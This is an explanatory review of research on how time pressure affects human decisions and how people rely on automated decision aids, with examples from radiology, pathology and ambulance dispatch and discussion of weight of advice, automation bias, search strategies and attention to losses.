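# Decisions under time pressure and the automated aids meant to help

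## What time pressure is and where a machine can step in

Time pressure means having less time than one needs, or feels one needs, to decide in one's usual way. It is common in emergency medicine, policing, auctions and negotiations. Psychologists have studied its effects on judgment for decades, and experimental economists began more recently. Newer research covers decision aids, automated systems that provide information, rank options or recommend a choice while a person makes the decision. Many people who use these aids are in a hurry, which may change how they use the machine's advice as well as how they decide without it.

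For example, a radiologist on a night shift might receive a head scan from the emergency department, where the doctors need to know whether there is bleeding inside the skull before they choose a treatment. The radiologist would normally go through every image, look up earlier scans and read the patient's notes, but the emergency team wants an answer in five minutes. A program has already processed the scan and can mark a suspicious area or propose a diagnosis, but the radiologist signs the report.

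*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 urgent scans that trainee radiologists read overnight. Senior colleagues later disagreed with 144 of the reports (14.5%), and in 56 cases (5.6%) the disagreement was serious enough to change the patient's treatment. The totals don't show how much of the disagreement came from hurry, since trainees also have less experience and may be tired.

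### When a deadline becomes pressure

Time pressure depends on how the time available compares with the time required, which varies with the task, the person's skill and how thorough they mean to be. Thirty seconds is plenty of time to check that a scan belongs to the right patient, but far too little to go through several hundred images. The clinical research protocol *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* uses a distinction from the psychologists Lisa Ordóñez and Lehman Benson. Any deadline creates a time constraint, but people are under time pressure only when the constraint makes them feel a need to cope with limited time.

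In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) asked participants to rate how much pressure they would feel in a task, given the time it required and the time available. They compared three models of the ratings, based on the ratio of the two times, the plain difference between them, and a relative difference, which sets the gap in proportion to the times involved. The relative difference fitted best, both for the group as a whole and for individuals. A weakness of the plain difference is that it treats being thirty seconds short on a one-minute task and on a one-hour task as equal pressure. However, participants rated described tasks, and people may judge pressure differently when working against a real clock.

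Experimenters often base a time limit on how long people take without one. *Intuition or Deliberation?*, a study of honesty in adolescents, set its limit at 1,200 milliseconds, about half the 2,461 milliseconds that unhurried participants took on average. A limit set this way still puts more pressure on slower participants. Judging by the spread of response times in the study, a fairly quick participant would lose around two-fifths of their usual time and a fairly slow one nearly three-fifths.

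Feeling short of time can affect decisions even when the time available is the same. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, asked 163 students each to pick 100 cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run, and to take no more than two seconds per card. The researchers told one group that this was typically enough time to learn the task and told the other that it typically was not. On average, the first group picked 22.49 more good cards than bad ones, and the second picked 9.14 more. In a footnote, the researchers report that they also varied the actual time per card. This made no significant difference, but they doubted that this part of the design had worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that telling people they lack time can worsen their choices, but it is poor evidence on whether the actual time matters less.

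### Deadlines, shared budgets and the cost of delay

The radiologist's five minutes are a deadline for a single decision. A radiologist with thirty scans to finish by morning must also decide how to divide the time among them, because every minute spent on an easy scan leaves one less for a hard one. Most laboratory studies set a limit for each task, according to Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*. They cite an exception by the economist Xavier Gabaix and colleagues, who set one limit for a whole set of tasks and found that people sensibly gave more time to the harder ones.

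The difference affects how far results apply to real work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice, and hurried them with a ten-second countdown per image. The researchers note that in clinics the pressure usually comes from the number of cases and seldom from a countdown.

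Other situations have no deadline, but people lose more the longer they wait. If the patient is bleeding, more brain tissue may die with each minute of further study. *When time is money* (1996) describes this as opportunity-cost time pressure, where a person can go wrong by deciding too soon or too late. Participants in its experiments mostly adapted well, but when delay cost them money, those told to put accuracy first had a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) also made payoffs shrink as participants deliberated over risky choices, and found that this made people decide faster.

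Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe the choice in such cases as picking a point on a speed-performance frontier, which is the best result a person can reach at each speed. A hard deadline removes part of the frontier, while a penalty that grows with delay keeps every point available but changes which one is worth choosing.

### Stakes, workload and stress

An urgent scan also brings other burdens that are easy to mistake for time pressure, such as high stakes, since a wrong report can kill. But high stakes and time pressure can occur separately. A team planning an operation weeks ahead has high stakes and plenty of time, while a hurried shopper choosing a checkout queue has almost nothing at stake.

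Heavy workload is harder to separate from time pressure because it often causes it. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes per scan on average. It also cites findings that radiologists may be interrupted every 4 to 12 minutes. Interruptions use up time, but they also break concentration, even when the doctor has plenty of time.

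Stress is a reaction, and people react differently. *The impact of time limitation*, a report on a queueing experiment, notes that the stress of limited time makes some people perform worse but stimulates others to do better. Some definitions of time pressure, such as Ordóñez and Benson's, include stress, but keeping the two separate helps when interpreting evidence. A hospital that compares its busiest nights with its quiet afternoons will find different error rates, but tiredness, sicker patients, interruptions or fear may contribute to the difference as much as lack of time.

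The usual remedy is an experiment that changes only the time limit. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn that if other features change too, the limit may interact with them in ways that are hard to untangle. Even when only the limit changes, a short deadline can still make people anxious. Researchers can at best measure the anxiety and check whether it explains the result.

### The stages of a decision

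Where could a program help the radiologist? Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a scheme that researchers on automation still use. It divides the functions that a machine can take over into four classes:

- information acquisition, such as finding and displaying the images;
- information analysis, such as working out that a bright patch is blood;
- decision and action selection, such as choosing to report a bleed and alert the surgeon;
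- action implementation, such as sending the report and placing the call.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe the "degree of automation" as rising when a machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. A warning light that only signals that something is wrong has a low degree of automation. An alarm that identifies the fault has a higher degree, and a system that also advises a response has a higher one still.

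Manzey and colleagues compared three levels of automation in an experiment with 56 engineering students, who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults and left the rest to the student. A second also listed the actions for the student to carry out. A third carried out the whole repair once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and plan. Another group worked without an aid. The aids improved performance and reduced the workload students felt, by amounts that depended on the degree of automation. However, students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control.

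The kinds of help that matter most under time pressure belong to different stages of this scheme. Prioritisation means that the machine orders or highlights information without removing any option. A program that moves a suspected bleed to the top of the worklist, or outlines a patch on the image, mostly supports information gathering, though it must do some analysis to select what to highlight. Preselection narrows the options that the person sees, at the extreme to a single recommended action, and belongs to the choosing stage. An independent analysis is a machine judgement formed separately from the person's, so that each can be used to check the other. It usually covers interpretation and may include a recommendation. Because the two judgements must be separate, it matters whether the doctor sees the machine's advice before or after forming their own judgement.

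Each kind of help shortens a different part of the work. Highlighting a patch on a scan saves the radiologist time searching, but they still have to interpret it. A recommendation to call the surgeon could save nearly all the time if the radiologist accepts it without checking. Checking it properly may take about as long as reading the scan without help.

### Following advice too much or too little

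Overreliance means following machine advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Measuring how often a person agrees with the machine doesn't reveal either one. A doctor who accepts every suggestion from an excellent program will have a good record but may be unable to spot its errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and criticise both agreement rates and final accuracy for this reason. They favour recording the person's first decision, the advice and the final decision. The informative cases are those in which only one of the first decision and the advice is correct.

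| First decision | Machine advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person used good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |

Researchers disagree about how to count the remaining cases. If the doctor and the program both miss the bleed and it is left out of the final report, the case counts as overreliance under an older method. A newer method excludes it, on the grounds that agreement cannot show whether the doctor could tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each method, so two published rates of overreliance may not measure the same thing.

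Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. It can cause overreliance, but a doctor can also over-rely on a program after checking carefully, by siding with it when it is wrong. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that the bias produces. In an omission error, a radiologist misses a bleed because the program did not flag it, and in a commission error, a radiologist reports a bleed that is not there because the program flagged one.

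For numerical judgements the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, the program gives 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward advice on average, although it would generally be rational to go halfway when the advice is well-meant and independent. Halfway is a sensible benchmark only if the adviser is about as accurate as the person.

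The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It turns negative if the person moves away from the advice, and many researchers then reset the value to 0, which can hide real distrust. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. If the pathologist in the example had reacted against the program and gone down to 30%, the ordinary formula would give −0.5, while the variant would give 0.25, which looks like mild acceptance.

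The weight of advice also doesn't show whether experts were right to move toward the program's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted how often experts crossed a medically important threshold, 25% tumor cells, to side with the program. In 560 assessments with AI, they did so 29 times when the program was right and 38 times when it was wrong. By this count the advice did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates were on average closer to the truth with the program than without it. The experts made their first estimates at least two weeks earlier, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency rather than an effect of the advice.

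### Speed, accuracy and a fair test

Faster decisions are usually less accurate because evidence takes time to collect. A single glance at a scan is unreliable, and further looks tend to cancel out earlier errors. If the errors of separate looks are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of looks, so taking one look instead of four doubles it. A person with little time also relies more on prior expectations, which work well for typical patients but badly for unusual ones. People can reduce the loss of accuracy by skipping less useful information.

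Hausfeld and Resnjanskij found that having less time made mistakes more likely. Among the pathology experts working without AI, the countdown raised the average error from 13.55 to 15.29 percentage points. This evidence is weaker because the difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, and time pressure had no significant overall effect once the analysis included the estimates made with AI.

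Outside experiments, the pattern can vanish or reverse. Hard cases take longer and also produce more errors, so slow decisions may look worse than quick ones. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij show that this can happen even when people use their time perfectly rationally. Skilled radiologists may also be both fast and accurate. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which reporting speed appeared to matter less for errors than other human and technical factors. This does not show that the same radiologist could read twice as fast without harm. Experiments can test that directly, but Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* relays a warning from Muroff and Berlin that many articles on the subject rest on few radiologists and few scans.

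A fair test of a machine aid needs results for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. Suppose a hurried doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, a program 90, and the doctor with the program 86. A study without the program's own score would report a gain of six scans, but it would not show that the doctor was wrong more often than right when overruling the program. A pair can even do worse than either member alone. In the experiment *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, performance was significantly worse when people and a machine generated options together than when either did so alone.

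Whoever scores best should not necessarily make the decision, since a hospital may care more about a missed bleed than a false alarm and may want a doctor to be responsible for the report. But the doctor has to have the same total time with and without the program when the two are compared. If that is thirty seconds, time spent reading the advice leaves less for the scan.

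## How people in a hurry use less information

A radiologist who has five minutes to read a scan that normally takes ten can save time in three ways. They can go through the same images faster, which is called acceleration. They can leave some of the images or notes unread, which is called filtering. Or they can decide by a simpler rule, for example by reporting a bleed as soon as one patch looks suspicious, without weighing it against the patient's history. A simpler rule usually needs less information, so people who switch to one tend to filter as well. But a person can also filter and still carefully weigh whatever they have read.

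Under a compensatory rule, a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. Under a noncompensatory rule, one attribute can settle the matter whatever the others are like. Suppose an ambulance dispatcher has to choose between two hospitals that have scores out of ten for specialist skill, closeness and free beds. The dispatcher gives these attributes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Hospital A scores 9, 2 and 2, and hospital B scores 7, 8 and 7. Weighted adding, the standard compensatory rule, gives:

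A = (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 2) = 5.5

B = (0.5 × 7) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 7) = 7.3

The dispatcher has to read six scores and do a fair amount of arithmetic before sending the patient to B. A hurried dispatcher might compare only the two scores for skill, the most important attribute, and send the patient to A. Psychologists call this noncompensatory rule lexicographic because a person who finds a tie moves on to the next attribute, just as someone alphabetizing two words looks at the second letters when the first ones match.

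Looking only at skill can still lead to the right choice. A would also have the higher weighted total if skill had more than about 74% of the weight and the other two attributes shared the rest in the same proportion as before.

### Recording how people search

A person's final choice seldom reveals how they made it. A dispatcher who picks option B may have weighed all the information or looked only at the distance. Process-tracing studies therefore record what people look at before they choose. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, a technical report with a 1988 journal version, used a program called Mouselab, which shows a grid of closed boxes, each containing one piece of information. A box opens when the participant moves the cursor into it and closes when the cursor leaves, and the program logs the order and length of every look.

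Acceleration shows up as less time per box. Filtering shows up as fewer boxes opened, or as more of the time going to the important ones. The evidence for a change of rule is mostly in the order. Someone who uses weighted adding tends to finish one option before starting the next, while someone who uses the lexicographic rule compares all the options on a single attribute. Payne and colleagues summarised the order in an index:

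search index = (moves within an option − moves within an attribute) ÷ (total of both kinds of move)

A person who makes three moves within an option and seven within an attribute scores (3 − 7) ÷ 10, or −0.4. The index runs from −1, when every move is within an attribute, to +1, when every move is within an option.

Such records show only what a person looked at. Someone can open a box and ignore what is in it, and someone who compares options attribute by attribute may still be adding up the differences. Many researchers therefore also check which rule best predicts the choices.

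### Which rules hold up when time runs out

Before testing people, Payne and colleagues ran a computer simulation to find out which rules a hurried person ought to use. They broke ten rules down into elementary steps, such as reading a value, multiplying two numbers or eliminating an option, and applied each rule to 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The number of steps served as a measure of effort, and a cap of 150, 100 or 50 steps stood in for a time limit. They scored each rule by how far it improved on picking at random:

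relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

"Value" here means the weighted total, so weighted adding with unlimited time scores 1 by definition. Weighted adding needed 160 steps on average, while the lexicographic rule needed 60.

Two other rules in the simulation are useful for comparison. Equal weighting adds up an option's scores without weighting them. Elimination by aspects starts with the most important attribute, removes every option below a cutoff, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. The table gives the accuracy of four rules under the loosest and tightest caps.

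| Rule | Similar weights, 150 steps | Similar weights, 50 steps | Very unequal weights, 150 steps | Very unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Equal weighting | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Weighted adding goes from the best strategy to the worst under severe time pressure because it evaluates one option at a time. When the simulated chooser runs out of steps, it takes the best option it has evaluated so far, and it may never have looked at the best one on the list. Payne and colleagues concluded that under such pressure it is important to learn something about every option early on.

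The best quick rule depends on the problem. Equal weighting did well when the attributes were about equally important, but these problems included options worse than another option on every attribute. When the researchers removed these options, the accuracy of equal weighting at 50 steps fell to 0.26 with similar weights and 0.18 with very unequal ones. The simulation also gives every step the same duration, although most people multiply more slowly than they read.

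### What people do as the limit tightens

Payne and colleagues then gave 16 students 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible payoffs. Half the choices had a 15-second limit, whereas participants in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds without a limit. The researchers played one of each student's choices for real money. In another experiment, ten students made the same kind of choices with a 25-second limit.

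| | No limit | 15-second limit | No limit | 25-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |

With 25 seconds, students clearly sped up and may have focused slightly more on the most likely outcome, but they searched in the same order as before. With 15 seconds, they sped up more, focused more, and moved toward comparing the gambles one attribute at a time. Payne and colleagues suggested that people first try to work faster, then use information more selectively, and change their decision rule only when the pressure becomes extreme.

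The number of boxes fits this account. The grid had 20, so a student who opened 23 could have seen everything once, while the average student with 15 seconds must have left at least three closed. The looser limit may mainly have reduced second looks. Readers react similarly to time limits. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 39 people who had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. As the limit fell from 90 to 30 seconds, the share of words they skipped rose from 31% to 39%, but the rate at which they went back to earlier words changed much more, falling from 0.59 to 0.32.

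Still, the evidence for a fixed order of responses is thin because it comes from comparing two small groups. With only ten students, a modest change of rule could easily go unnoticed. Even with 15 seconds, the shift in the search index fell just short of statistical significance, although students divided their time among the attributes significantly less evenly. The tests also treated each student's many choices as almost independent, which can make an effect look more certain than it is.

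Later studies give more support to the idea that people change rules under pressure. In *Inferences under time pressure*, Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008) ran three experiments in which people searched a computerised information board before making a judgement. The researchers limited the time for each choice in some conditions and made slowness costly in others. The lexicographic rule best predicted people's judgements under high pressure of either kind, while a weighted sum of all the information did so under low pressure. This matches simulations in *When time is money*, where the lexicographic rule did very well when delay was costly. More recently, the eye-tracking study *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios* found that people choosing between losses at different times had shorter looks and a lower search index under pressure.

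Many people still weigh all the information when hurried. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes an experiment by Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher (2018), who asked people to choose quickly between two job candidates with three to five attributes of known importance. Adding up all the attributes, weighted by importance, best fitted the choices of 59% of participants, while a rule that relies on the most important attribute on which the candidates differ best fitted those of only 29%. The weighted adders were more accurate and no slower. Their response times also fitted weighted adding, since they slowed down when the candidates' totals were close, while the others slowed down when the candidates tied on the top attribute.

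The layout of the information may explain some of the disagreement. Mouselab shows one box at a time, so nobody can take in a whole option at a glance. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) taught people one of two simple rules for comparing countries on seven economic statistics, then gave them two seconds per choice. One group counted how many statistics favoured each country. The other used "take-the-best", choosing by the most important statistic on which the countries differed.

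When coloured ticks and crosses appeared in random order, the people who counted did as well as before, but those using take-the-best often failed to apply their rule because they had to search for the right statistic. The researchers then replaced the ticks and crosses with words and listed the statistics in order of importance, and the result reversed. The experiments show that using less information can take longer when a person first has to find the relevant part. Participants had to use the rule they had learned, so the experiments don't show what people would choose to do.

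### Deciding in advance to know less

In the studies so far, people mostly cut their search short as they went along. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Amount of Information* (Letmathe and Noll, 2021), students had to decide at the start how much information to buy. They played the manager of a cake factory deciding whether to restart a machine without knowing future demand. They could buy up to eleven forecasts in a single order, each costing more than the last. Students with 13 seconds per round bought 5.39 forecasts on average, compared with 6.18 for students with no time limit.

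The time limit can't have forced many students to buy less, because those under time pressure finished in 5.81 seconds on average and ran out of time in only 5 of 700 rounds. Even those with no limit needed only 8.33 seconds. So the countdown seems to have worked mainly by making people feel short of time. The effect is also fragile, since it was only weakly significant when the researchers analysed time pressure alone, and no longer significant when they also left out students who never bought a forecast. In another experiment, where forecasts were half the price, students under time pressure bought slightly more than the others, 6.70 against 6.34. People in a hurry therefore don't always want less information, at least when it is cheap and takes no longer to order.

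### Whether faster processing is real

When people spend less time on each item, they may be thinking faster or just thinking less. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe models in which a person collects noisy samples of evidence until the total reaches a threshold. In these models, someone in a hurry can think faster by collecting samples more quickly, or think less by accepting a lower threshold. Both speed up the decision, but a lower threshold means deciding on weaker evidence. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) tests a version of the second idea, in which people limit the time they spend by lowering the threshold as a decision drags on.

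Brain recordings offer some support for the idea that people process information faster under time pressure. In *Accelerated Neurocomputation in Human Decision-Making Under Time Pressure*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical signals from the brain while people made a series of risky choices, and analysed how the signals reflected the value of the options. Under time pressure, people computed these values more intensively and then spent less time selecting an option. The researchers concluded that the brain speeds up its work rather than suppressing any part of it. But they also found that participants based their valuations mainly on what they might gain, which suggests that fast, thorough processing can still leave out important information.

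People in a hurry may also put in more effort. *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty* (2000) reports that people with a deadline felt more anxious but more energetic than people without one. Some of the time that people save would have done little to improve their decisions anyway. In the gambling experiment by Payne and colleagues, students with no time limit also got faster with practice, and their accuracy barely changed.

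In an experiment by Bai and colleagues, people with less time to read sped up, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost time. They read about 166 words a minute when they had 90 seconds and about 192 when they had 30, an increase of only 16% when their time was cut by two-thirds. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the text fell from 83% to 59%. The experiment can't separate the harm done by reading faster from the harm done by skipping and not rereading.

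### The case for leaving things out

If people can't speed up enough, they have to leave something out. Many psychologists regard this as a sensible adaptation. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. With little time, a person cannot make proper use of all the information.
2. Some pieces of information matter much more to the choice than others.
3. The person can tell which pieces these are before reading them.
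4. The person reads those pieces first and drops the rest.
5. The dropped pieces would seldom have led to a much better choice.

If all five hold, dropping the least important information costs less than racing through everything or stopping partway down the list.

Weighted adding did very badly with 50 steps in the simulation, which supports the premise that time is too short to use all the information. The premise is weaker when there are only a few attributes, as in the case of the job candidates, where many people managed to weigh them up quickly. Ignoring some information can also help people who have plenty of time. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* points out that simple rules often beat complex ones when the world is very uncertain, because a complex rule depends more heavily on a model that may be wrong.

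Attributes differ in importance more in some problems than in others. According to Pachur (2022), a noncompensatory rule is appropriate when one attribute is much more important than the others, while equal weighting is better when their importance is more even or unknown. In the hospital example, skill has half the weight, which isn't enough to make up for A's low scores on the other attributes.

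There is good evidence that people in a hurry can choose well which information to ignore. In *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting*, Oh, Beck and colleagues (2016) had people classify items using several clues of differing reliability. With enough time, participants weighted all the clues almost perfectly. With less than a second, they dropped the least informative ones first. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* describes a similar pattern: people relied mostly on one feature when they had to be fast and used the others as they got more time.

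Dropping information may also do little harm. In *Search costs and adaptive consumers*, Sonntag made shoppers wait longer to see each product attribute. They looked at less than half of the information, but the quality of their choices did not change. These shoppers had no deadline, though, so they could still take extra time over a hard choice.

#### When the unread item decides the matter

Now suppose a third hospital, C, scores 10 for skill and 8 for closeness but 0 for free beds. A dispatcher who reads only the skill scores sends the patient to C, which has no room. The low weight on free beds may have been reasonable, because most hospitals have some and the number rarely matters. But a weight describes how much an attribute matters in general, and an attribute that rarely matters can still be decisive in a particular case.

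Even weighted adding fails here, since C's total of 7.4 narrowly beats B's 7.3. The dispatcher would have to rule out any hospital without beds, and check for this before time ran out. Someone who has not read the bed count cannot know that it matters in this case. The argument for filtering is therefore based on average results, and it is much weaker where a rare exception can be disastrous.

People in a hurry sometimes decide after looking at only one of two options. In the eye-tracking study *Time to Pay Attention?*, this was more common under time pressure, and some people chose a sure gain without ever looking at the gamble on offer. The value of the first option they saw also influenced whether they looked further, which suggests that they stopped once they had found something good enough. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reports that a one-second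 limit cut the average number of looks at a gamble from 5.70 to 2.28, and at the certain option from 4.11 to 2.73. People therefore cut back most on the option they looked at more when they had no time limit.

#### When people misjudge what matters

Most experiments tell participants how important each attribute is, or let them practise until they know. At work, people often have to judge this for themselves. A dispatcher who wrongly believes that free beds matter most might have to choose between B and a hospital D that scores 4 for skill, 5 for closeness and 9 for beds. Going by beds alone, the dispatcher picks D, even though D's total under the correct weights is 5.3 and B's is 7.3. With weighted adding, B would still win by 7.3 to 6.8 even if the dispatcher gave beds a weight of 0.5 and skill only 0.2. Under a compensatory rule like this, the other attributes can make up for a wrong weight,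 whereas a person who looks at only one attribute depends entirely on having chosen the right one.

People may also look at information first for reasons other than its importance to a good decision. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, participants made choices that affected both their own payoff and someone else's. Under high time pressure, they looked disproportionately at their own payoff for about the first 0.3 seconds, a bias that was not significant when they had more time. Looking at their own payoff first is an efficient way for selfish people to filter information, but it gives people who want to be fair the wrong information first.

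Practice can help people choose accurately under time pressure. In the 15-second experiment by Payne and colleagues, students' relative accuracy with the time limit rose from 0.33 in the first half of the session to 0.63 in the second. Without the limit, it was 0.63 in the first half and 0.61 in the second. The students had learned to choose quickly with no measurable loss of accuracy, but only after making many similar choices in a short time. *The importance of learning when making inferences* argues that people learn which decision rules to use by seeing which ones succeed and fail. A dispatcher who seldom hears what happened to the patient has little chance to learn this way.

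## Whether hurry turns attention to bad news

When people don't have time to read everything, they may focus on negative information, meaning the harm an option could do, and ignore the rest. An emergency team waiting for a head scan, for example, may be considering a clot-dissolving drug that can help a patient whose stroke comes from a blocked artery but can kill one whose stroke comes from bleeding. A doctor who might read equally about the drug's benefits and dangers if given an hour to decide might read only about the dangers if given two minutes.

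Discussions of this research often run together four claims about people in a hurry:

- they look longer at negative information;
- they give it more weight when they judge an option;
- they dislike losses more;
- they see more threat, in that bad outcomes seem likelier or worse to them.

To tell which of these four claims is true, researchers have to measure something besides a person's choice. Suppose gamble A gives equal chances of winning $10 and losing $6, and gamble B gives equal chances of winning $20 and losing $16. Each is worth $2 on average. If a hurried person picks A, they may have read only the amounts to lose and taken the smaller one. They may instead have read everything and counted each dollar of loss double, which makes A worth −$1 and B −$6. Or the chance of losing may have felt more like 60%, which makes A worth $0.40 and B −$1.60. A person who counts losses double may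 dislike losing more, or may only have given more weight to the information about losses.

### Weighing bad news and looking at it

Wright (1974) studied "harassed" decision makers, who had to judge products under time limits or distraction. As Wegier and Spaniol (2015) describe the task in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, participants received information about various cars and chose one under different levels of time pressure. A model of how they used the information showed that as the pressure rose, negative information counted for more and positive information for less.

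Wright's experiment therefore measured how much weight people gave to bad scores, not whether they looked for them. A person has to read a car's score before knowing that it is bad, so someone can give bad scores extra weight without having searched for them.

Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, recorded what people looked at. In their study, 36 people chose between two gambles at a time, with 8, 16 or 32 seconds per choice. The two gambles had the same average payoff but differed in how widely the outcomes varied, in the amounts to win and lose, and in the chances of winning and losing. Participants could get each of these pieces of information one at a time, in any order.

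When participants had 8 seconds to choose between gambles, they tended to spend more time looking at the amount they could lose and the chance of losing it. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at the amount they could win and the chance of winning it. They also made less risky choices with 8 seconds than with 16 or 32, picking gambles with less variable outcomes or smaller amounts to win and lose.

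This is good evidence for the claim that time pressure changes what people look at, because the same kind of information was available at every time limit and people's preference for it reversed. It is weaker evidence for the other claims. The information people preferred was related to their choices, but either could have influenced the other. Looking at a large loss may make someone avoid a gamble, and someone who already wants a safe choice may look at the losses to find one. The less risky gambles also had smaller wins, so people who chose them may have disliked uncertainty in general. The design may matter too, since *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Consumer Researcher's summary of a meta-analysis, links comparisons of high with low pressure to heavier reliance on negative information.

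In *Time Pressure Reverses Risk Preferences*, Saqib and Chan cite Svenson and Edland (1987) and the two earlier studies as evidence that negative information stands out more and has more impact under time pressure. People who focus on a danger might also look for ways to reduce it. A doctor who reads about the danger of bleeding, for example, might ask whether lowering the patient's blood pressure first would make the drug safer.

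People under time pressure can pay more attention to negative information than they otherwise would and still spend less time on it than on positive information. Saqib and Chan note that this may have happened in *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty*. That experiment used scenarios with a safe and a risky action, and varied how much effort the safe action took. The deadline's effects depended on the scenario, particularly on this effort, so the effort of avoiding a danger seems to matter as well as the danger itself.

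Response times also fit poorly with the idea that people in a hurry dwell on losses. Wegier and Spaniol had 40 students choose between a sure amount and a gamble, in some problems to win money and in others to avoid losing it. With little pressure, students took 5.3 seconds over losses and 3.9 over gains. With a limit based on their own practice times, they took 2.8 and 2.6 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, a one-second limit likewise removed most of the extra time that people spent on losses. These results show that people with more time already give losses extra thought, and that hurry reduces it. They don't show that hurried people neglect losses, because a tight limit leaves little room for any difference in response times.

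### Disliking losses and seeing threats

In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) suggest that Ben Zur and Breznitz's participants chose cautiously because time pressure made them more loss averse. Loss aversion means that losing a sum hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann inferred loss aversion from choices, so their experiments don't show what people looked at.

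The published version of *Tempus fugit* reports that, with gambles that combined gains and losses, time pressure made people both more loss averse and more gain seeking, depending on how the researchers framed the gambles. A general shift of attention toward bad news would not make people keener on gains. The researchers think that people in a hurry may care more about the overall chance of breaking even.

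Someone who cares only about breaking even is paying attention to negative information but may still take bad risks. They would choose a 10% chance of losing $1,000 over a 20% chance of losing $10, because the first gamble is less likely to lose money.

Saqib and Chan came closest to measuring whether hurried people see more threat. They asked 102 Americans to imagine choosing between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100. Some participants imagined winning these amounts, and others imagined losing them. Half of the participants had only seven seconds to choose. Afterwards, with no time limit, everyone estimated how likely they were to win or lose the $100. Participants who had hurried gave higher estimates than the others for both the loss and the gain. Hurry seems to have made the most extreme outcome feel more likely, whether it was good or bad. Because participants gave these estimates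 after choosing, some may have adjusted them to justify their choice.

A person can also feel threatened by the deadline without seeing any more danger in the options. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, surveyed 220 experienced managers and other professionals about a recent decision they made under time pressure. The pressure could increase both positive and negative emotions, and people could see it as a hindrance or as a challenge that improved the decision. Stress itself may not make people more sensitive to bad news in every way. Wegier and Spaniol cite research in which stress improved learning from positive outcomes and impaired learning from negative ones.

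### Bad news or whatever matters most

Maule and Summers prefer the explanation that people under time pressure keep the information they consider important, whether good or bad, and ignore the rest. The possible loss is often the most important thing to know, which would account for the results of Wright and of Ben Zur and Breznitz. But Svenson, Edland and Slovic (1990) found that people under time pressure favoured positive information. Maule and Summers attribute the conflict to differences between the studies in how important the positive and negative information was.

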